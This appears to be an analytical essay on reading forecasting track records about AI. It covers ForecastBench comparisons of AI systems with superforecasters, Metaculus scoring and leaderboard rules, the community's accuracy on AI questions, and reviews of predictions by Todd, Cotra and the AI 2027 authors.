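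For market questions, the institute measures difficulty by the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due, and subtracts it from the forecaster's score. The adjusted score therefore shows how much more or less accurate the forecaster was than the market. Comparing these scores across years is fair only if markets were about as accurate in 2024 as they are now. If markets have improved, beating them by a given amount was easier in 2024.

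In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall. A test of equal accuracy between superforecasters and the leading system, from the company Cassi AI, gave a p-value of 0.41, so the data don't show which is more accurate. The institute also warned that its extrapolation grows less reliable with time. Cassi had also moved ahead on market questions, and by August it scored 76.6 on them, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters.

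Good Judgment, which sells superforecasts and so has a commercial stake in the answer, objected in April in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that the comparison was not head-to-head and that the superforecasters had worked alone, under severe time pressure. *Not So Fast*, its reply to the July claim, added that AI systems keep improving while the human baseline stays fixed, and that the leading systems may mostly copy market prices. GPT-4.5's forecasts had correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompts.

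The complaint about the frozen baseline is fair, and no difficulty adjustment can show how well superforecasters would do today. Copying market prices is a weaker explanation for Cassi's lead. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that submitting the price shown to entrants, which was ten days old, would score about 70.9 on market questions. Even submitting the price from the due date would score only 72.3. The superforecasters also saw the market prices, and some of their written explanations mention them.

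Dominus's larger criticism is about what the market scores mean. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after a correction for multiple tests. Dominus describes this as failing to beat the price entrants were shown, but the test used the price on the due date, which was somewhat more accurate and wasn't in any prompt. The published scores also shift when no forecasts have changed. The superforecasters' score fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August because the index includes the average difficulty of all questions in the pool, and that average had risen by 37%.

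The August analysis also found Ann's problem in real data. When the market's squared error rose by 1 unit, the average forecaster's rose by only about 0.67. Subtracting the market's full error therefore overcorrects, which makes forecasters who answer hard questions look better than they should. Adjusting for the superforecasters' mix of questions had a negligible effect, moving their lead over the market from 0.0173 to 0.0179.

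The institute told Dominus that it uses the due-date price because entrants on the main leaderboard have tools and other aids. It had also tested its adjustment in simulations. Dominus reports that the resulting rankings correlated at 0.91 with the true ones, compared with 0.64 for rankings based on plain Brier scores.

A single overall score may also hide differences in skill between dataset questions and market questions. In July, 17 AI submissions ranked above the superforecasters on an early leaderboard of dataset questions, but only two ranked above them on market questions. Murphy found a similar split in Grok 4.20, which beat a simple baseline by 4.7 points on dataset questions and trailed it by 1.9 on market questions, though the second gap could be chance. If skill at the two kinds of question is partly separate, no method that assigns each forecaster one ability can establish who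 is better in general. ForecastBench gives each kind half the weight, and a different weighting could change the ranking.

The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, which would reduce the need to extrapolate. On 19 November, Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, still cited the July results as evidence that AI equals or beats top human forecasters. Metaculus provides a more direct comparison because people and AI systems forecast the same questions there. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). The gap had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

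## How should track records on AI questions be read?

Three choices shape a forecaster's record on AI. Platforms choose which questions to publish, forecasters choose which of those to answer, and many forecasters also write their own predictions in essays or blog posts, where they choose the subject, wording and deadline. The 2017 study by Merkle and colleagues examined only how people choose among questions others had published. It found that good forecasters answer more of those questions, but this doesn't apply to self-written predictions, because anyone can lengthen a list of them with safe ones.

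### How Metaculus scores forecasters

Metaculus uses two main scores, which Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines. Both start from the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. The baseline score compares a forecast with giving every outcome the same probability. On a yes-or-no question, if p is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome,

baseline score = 100 × (1 + log₂ p)

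A forecast of 50% scores 0. A forecast of 80% scores +68 if the event happens and −132 if it doesn't. Easy questions raise this score, as they improve a Brier score. Ann, who always knows the true probability, would expect to score about 71 on an event with a 5% chance and about 3 on one with a 40% chance.

The peer score is 100 times the average difference between the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave the actual outcome and the logarithms for everyone else on the same question. If three people gave the actual outcome 80%, 60% and 40%, their peer scores are about +49, +6 and −55. The scores on any question add up to zero. Metaculus adopted the measure because it compensates for question difficulty, so it suits comparisons between people who lack the time to answer the same questions. Like other relative scores, it still depends on who else forecast on each question.

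A plain average of peer scores made a poor leaderboard. When Metaculus tried one, the top places went to people who had answered fewer than five questions and been very lucky. With a minimum of 30 questions, the winners had all answered between 30 and 40, and raising or lowering the minimum shifted that range with it. Metaculus settled on treating anyone with fewer than 40 questions as if they had answered 40, with a score of zero on each one added.

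The rule has since changed, according to Metaculus' *Medals FAQ*. The leaderboard now divides the sum of a person's peer scores by their total coverage. Total coverage adds up the share of each question's lifetime during which the person had an active forecast, and coverage below 30 counts as 30. Someone who earns 400 points with a coverage of 20 therefore gets 13.3 instead of 20, and ranks below someone who earns 900 points with a coverage of 60, who gets 15.

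This deals with luck better than with question choice. Once a forecaster has answered well over 30 questions, answering one on which they expect a smaller lead over other forecasters than usual is likely to lower their average. Metaculus has acknowledged that strategic users may skip questions for this reason. Tournaments remove that incentive by adding up peer scores and counting unanswered questions as zero. The baseline leaderboard also adds up scores, so a medal there may depend heavily on how many questions the forecaster answered. The site-wide leaderboards combine AI with every other subject, so a high rank isn't a track record on AI specifically.

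### Metaculus's record on AI questions

Metaculus combines its users' forecasts into a community prediction, a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. In October 2025, Metaculus put the community prediction's average peer score at 12.9, well above the average forecaster's score of zero, but that figure covers all subjects. The detailed figures for AI are from 2023 and are best read as a record of past accuracy.

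*Exploring Metaculus' community predictions* (Grilo, 2023) reported that the community's average Brier score was 0.126 over all questions and 0.237 in the category "artificial intelligence". Grilo described the second figure as close to random, since answering 50% every time scores 0.25. Grilo's category averages ranged from about 0.04 at the 5th percentile to 0.30 at the 95th, but the average category had only 27 resolved questions, so some of that spread is chance.

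The difference between 0.126 and 0.237 could come from the questions themselves, so it doesn't show that the community is worse at AI. Someone who knew every true probability would score about 0.126 on events with a 15% chance and 0.237 on events with a 39% chance. The "community" is also a different group of people on each question. Peer scores don't solve this, since they too depend on who answers.

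Metaculus disputed the "near chance" reading with an analysis of 64 resolved yes-or-no questions from four AI-related categories. The community scored 0.207 on these questions. The Metaculus Prediction, which gives more weight to people with good past records and pushes the result towards 0 or 1, scored 0.182. Metaculus said the figure of 0.237 came from a small subset of its AI questions. Widening the definition of an AI question was enough to improve the community's score by 0.03.

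Metaculus also pointed out that even a perfectly calibrated forecaster does worse than 0.207, on average, on events with a true probability between 30% and 70%. In its simulation, a perfectly calibrated community would have scored worse than 0.207 on these questions nearly a quarter of the time. This is a good argument that skilful forecasters could score 0.207, but it doesn't show that the community was skilful. A forecaster who answers 50% every time is also easy to beat. Grilo calculated that someone who gave 36.5% to every question in the narrower category, the share that resolved "yes", would have scored 0.232. Nobody knew that share in advance, but the community did slightly worse than this, at 0.237, while the Metaculus Prediction did much better, at 0.168.

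Grilo's figures also include a result that makes sense only as an effect of which questions were scored. On AI questions, the Metaculus Prediction scored 0.128 at the moment of resolution and a better 0.107 a year earlier, although forecasts don't normally get worse as the answer approaches. The first figure covers 46 questions, but the second covers only the 13 that were already open a year before they resolved. No forecaster chose those 13, but they were probably easier. Grilo found that across the whole site, longer-lived questions tended to resolve "yes" less often.

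### Did almost everyone underestimate AI?

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared four groups' forecasts of AI progress over 18 months. Todd concluded that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

The comparison is sounder for superforecasters, experts and the public than for company leaders. Todd's figures for the first three groups come largely from LEAP, a panel that Todd joined in August 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes how LEAP puts monthly sets of questions to its panellists. Where these groups forecast the same benchmark for the same date, choice of questions can't explain the gap between them. Company leaders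 did not answer a common set of questions as a group, and Todd judges them by their public statements, for which they chose the subjects and dates themselves.

Todd counts five formal forecasts of his own, two of which missed.

| Quantity and date | What others expected | Todd's forecast | What had happened by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics), end of 2026 | Mostly less than Todd | 32% | 94% by September |
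| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming), end of 2026 | Less than Todd on average | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Mostly 3 hours | 6 hours | Passed 3 hours in April |
| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | Mostly 4% | An interval that included the result | 5.7% |
| Annualised AI revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $225 billion for frontier AI | $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic by July |

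Todd published this tally in October, with ten weeks of 2026 left. The best score on a benchmark can only rise, so a forecast that was too low can be proven wrong months early, while one that was too high can't be proven wrong until the deadline. Underestimates therefore show up first, and Todd's revenue forecast may yet prove much too high. But the timing can't explain the largest misses. By the end of 2025, the LiveCodeBench Pro score was already more than double what Todd had expected for the end of 2026.

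Choosing or grading predictions differently can completely change how accurate company leaders appear. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) covers twelve predictions about AI that its editors consider the "loudest". By August, five had settled and only one had come true. Three of the four misses were by heads of AI companies: Dario Amodei on AI writing 90% of code, Elon Musk on AI smarter than any human, and Sam Altman on AI agents joining the workforce. Todd judged company leaders more favorably, partly because he looked at how late their predictions came true. He found that what they expected in six months typically took six to 18 months. A prediction that comes true a year late is a small error by his measure, though the ledger grades it as a miss.

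"Almost everyone" also depends on who is asked. In a survey AI Digest ran around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast AI progress to the end of the year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, against an actual 40.7%. The median was too high on one programming benchmark (88% against 80.9%), 20 points too low on a cybersecurity benchmark, and far too low on the combined revenue of three AI companies ($16 billion against $30.4 billion). AI Digest had recruited mainly through its newsletter and on X, and half the participants expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. They did about as well on the benchmarks as participants who expected this later (p = 0.39).

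### Predictions that forecasters write themselves

Forecasters who write their own questions also decide how hard those questions are. Usually no peer score can correct for this, because nobody else has answered them.

In January 2026, the AI forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra listed ten tasks on her blog. She gave AI about an 80% chance of managing each of five tasks by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for each of five harder ones. In her August review, *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), she reported that AI had clearly solved the hardest problem of the year's International Mathematical Olympiad and clearly could not yet organise a wedding for 100 guests. Several other tasks were hard to judge. She had given AI a 20% chance of writing a publishable mathematics paper from scratch. By August it had settled more than a dozen open questions, but readers objected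 that it still couldn't explain its results well enough to write the paper. Cotra considered the prediction beaten "in spirit", because she had mostly been thinking of the mathematics.

Overall, she judged that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. She both made the predictions and judged them, though she consulted two AI models. She also noted that she had picked the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks are easier for AI, so her list may overstate how fast AI is improving at work in general.

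The grade given to *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that depicts very rapid progress, varied with the method of grading. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) assessed their own scenario and found, averaging by category, that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. Averaging over individual predictions gave 75%, and the median prediction was at 84%. They thought the category figure was the better guide, and in July they raised their estimate to about 75% as more data arrived.

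### AI outcomes move together

A forecaster who gets ten AI questions right may have been right about only one thing, such as how fast AI would progress. If AI progresses faster than most people expect, scores on mathematics, programming and computer-use benchmarks will probably all exceed the forecasts, and so will revenue. Epoch AI notes that results on the survey's five benchmarks are closely correlated, perhaps because they all reflect one underlying capability.

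The cost of this is easy to calculate. If every pair of a forecaster's n scores has correlation r, their average is only as informative as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent scores. With r = 0.5, ten questions are worth 1.8 independent ones, and a hundred are still worth less than 2. The true correlation is unknown and probably varies. The survey's median forecast, for example, was too high on one benchmark and too low on another in the same year. Metaculus reduces the weight of tournament questions that are highly correlated with others, but its 2023 simulation assumed that the 64 AI questions resolved independently. Allowing for correlation would probably have widened the range of scores that a well-calibrated community could get by chance.

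A forecaster with a fixed view of AI can look accurate in one period and inaccurate in the next. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, an early review of 259 AI questions, found weak evidence that the community had expected more progress than occurred. Todd found the opposite error in 2025 and 2026. A sceptic would have looked accurate in the first period and an enthusiast in the second, even if neither was much good at predicting when progress would speed up.

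### Most long-range forecasts have not resolved

By March 2023, only 50 of the 199 questions in Grilo's AI category had resolved, and on average the questions were due to close in 2043. Only one had been open long enough for Grilo to score a forecast made three years before it resolved.

The long-range questions that resolve early are also a biased sample, because a question like "Will AI do this by 2035?" can resolve "yes" tomorrow but normally can't resolve "no" for years. Metaculus gives the example of ten five-year questions, each with a 50% chance of resolving "yes" within a week and otherwise resolving "no" at the end. If five resolve in the first week, an optimist who said 99% to all ten will have a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0001 at that point, but a very poor 0.49 after five years. Metaculus keeps such questions in the five-year leaderboard to which it first assigned them, so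 that optimists don't get early credit. Informal reviews of AI forecasts rarely have any such safeguard.

This doesn't excuse every early miss. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve an open mathematics problem of the stature of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. But researchers who expected a similar achievement too soon, say in 2035, could not yet have been proved wrong.

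Success over one year is also weak evidence of accuracy on longer forecasts. Two people can agree on how fast benchmark scores will rise and still disagree by decades about when AI will do all human work, because one of them places less importance on what the benchmarks measure. Epoch AI describes this as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that such AI is decades away.

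### Reading Ajeya Cotra's 2025 record

Cotra's forecasts in the AI Digest survey are easier to assess than her own list of tasks, because hundreds of other people answered the same questions. The organisers asked eleven: five about benchmarks, four about whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of particular risks, one about revenue and one about public concern. Ten produced a result, since OpenAI had dropped one of the risk categories. Cotra reviewed her answers to all eleven on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, so she could not have improved her record by skipping questions, although the organisers' choice of subjects may have suited her.

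She finished third. Between 317 and 380 people answered each of the seven numerical questions, and her errors look different when compared with theirs. She wrote that she had "completely bombed" the revenue question, forecasting about $17 billion when the answer was about $30.5 billion. But the median forecast was $16 billion, so at least half the participants did worse. She also overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark, and the difficulty of the questions could not explain that.

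Cotra's forecasts date from 13 December 2024, about a week before OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best FrontierMath score from about 2% to 24%. Anyone who answered later could take that into account. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives an idea of how much this helped. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* review, came 41st of 413 overall but 8th of the 138 who answered before the o3 announcement. His colleague Jonas Vollmer came 10th overall and 8th of the 275 who answered afterwards. Cotra came third overall despite forecasting early, so she must have been among the top three of the earlier group.

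It is unknown how much of her third place was luck. Ten correlated questions are a small sample, and someone in a field of 400 would have come third even if all were equally skilled. A high place in a second survey would be much better evidence of skill. Her errors in 2025 are also a poor guide to the direction of her later ones. She was too optimistic about benchmarks that year, but her prediction that AI would complete half of software tasks that take a skilled person 24 hours by the end of 2026 already looked too cautious by early March.

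The survey is even less useful for judging her most consequential forecasts. In January 2026 she gave a 10% chance that AI could almost fully automate AI research by the end of the year. If that doesn't happen, her Brier score on the question will be 0.01, and a sceptic who said 1% will have 0.0001. That difference would be tiny in an average over many questions, and it wouldn't show which of them had judged the risk better.
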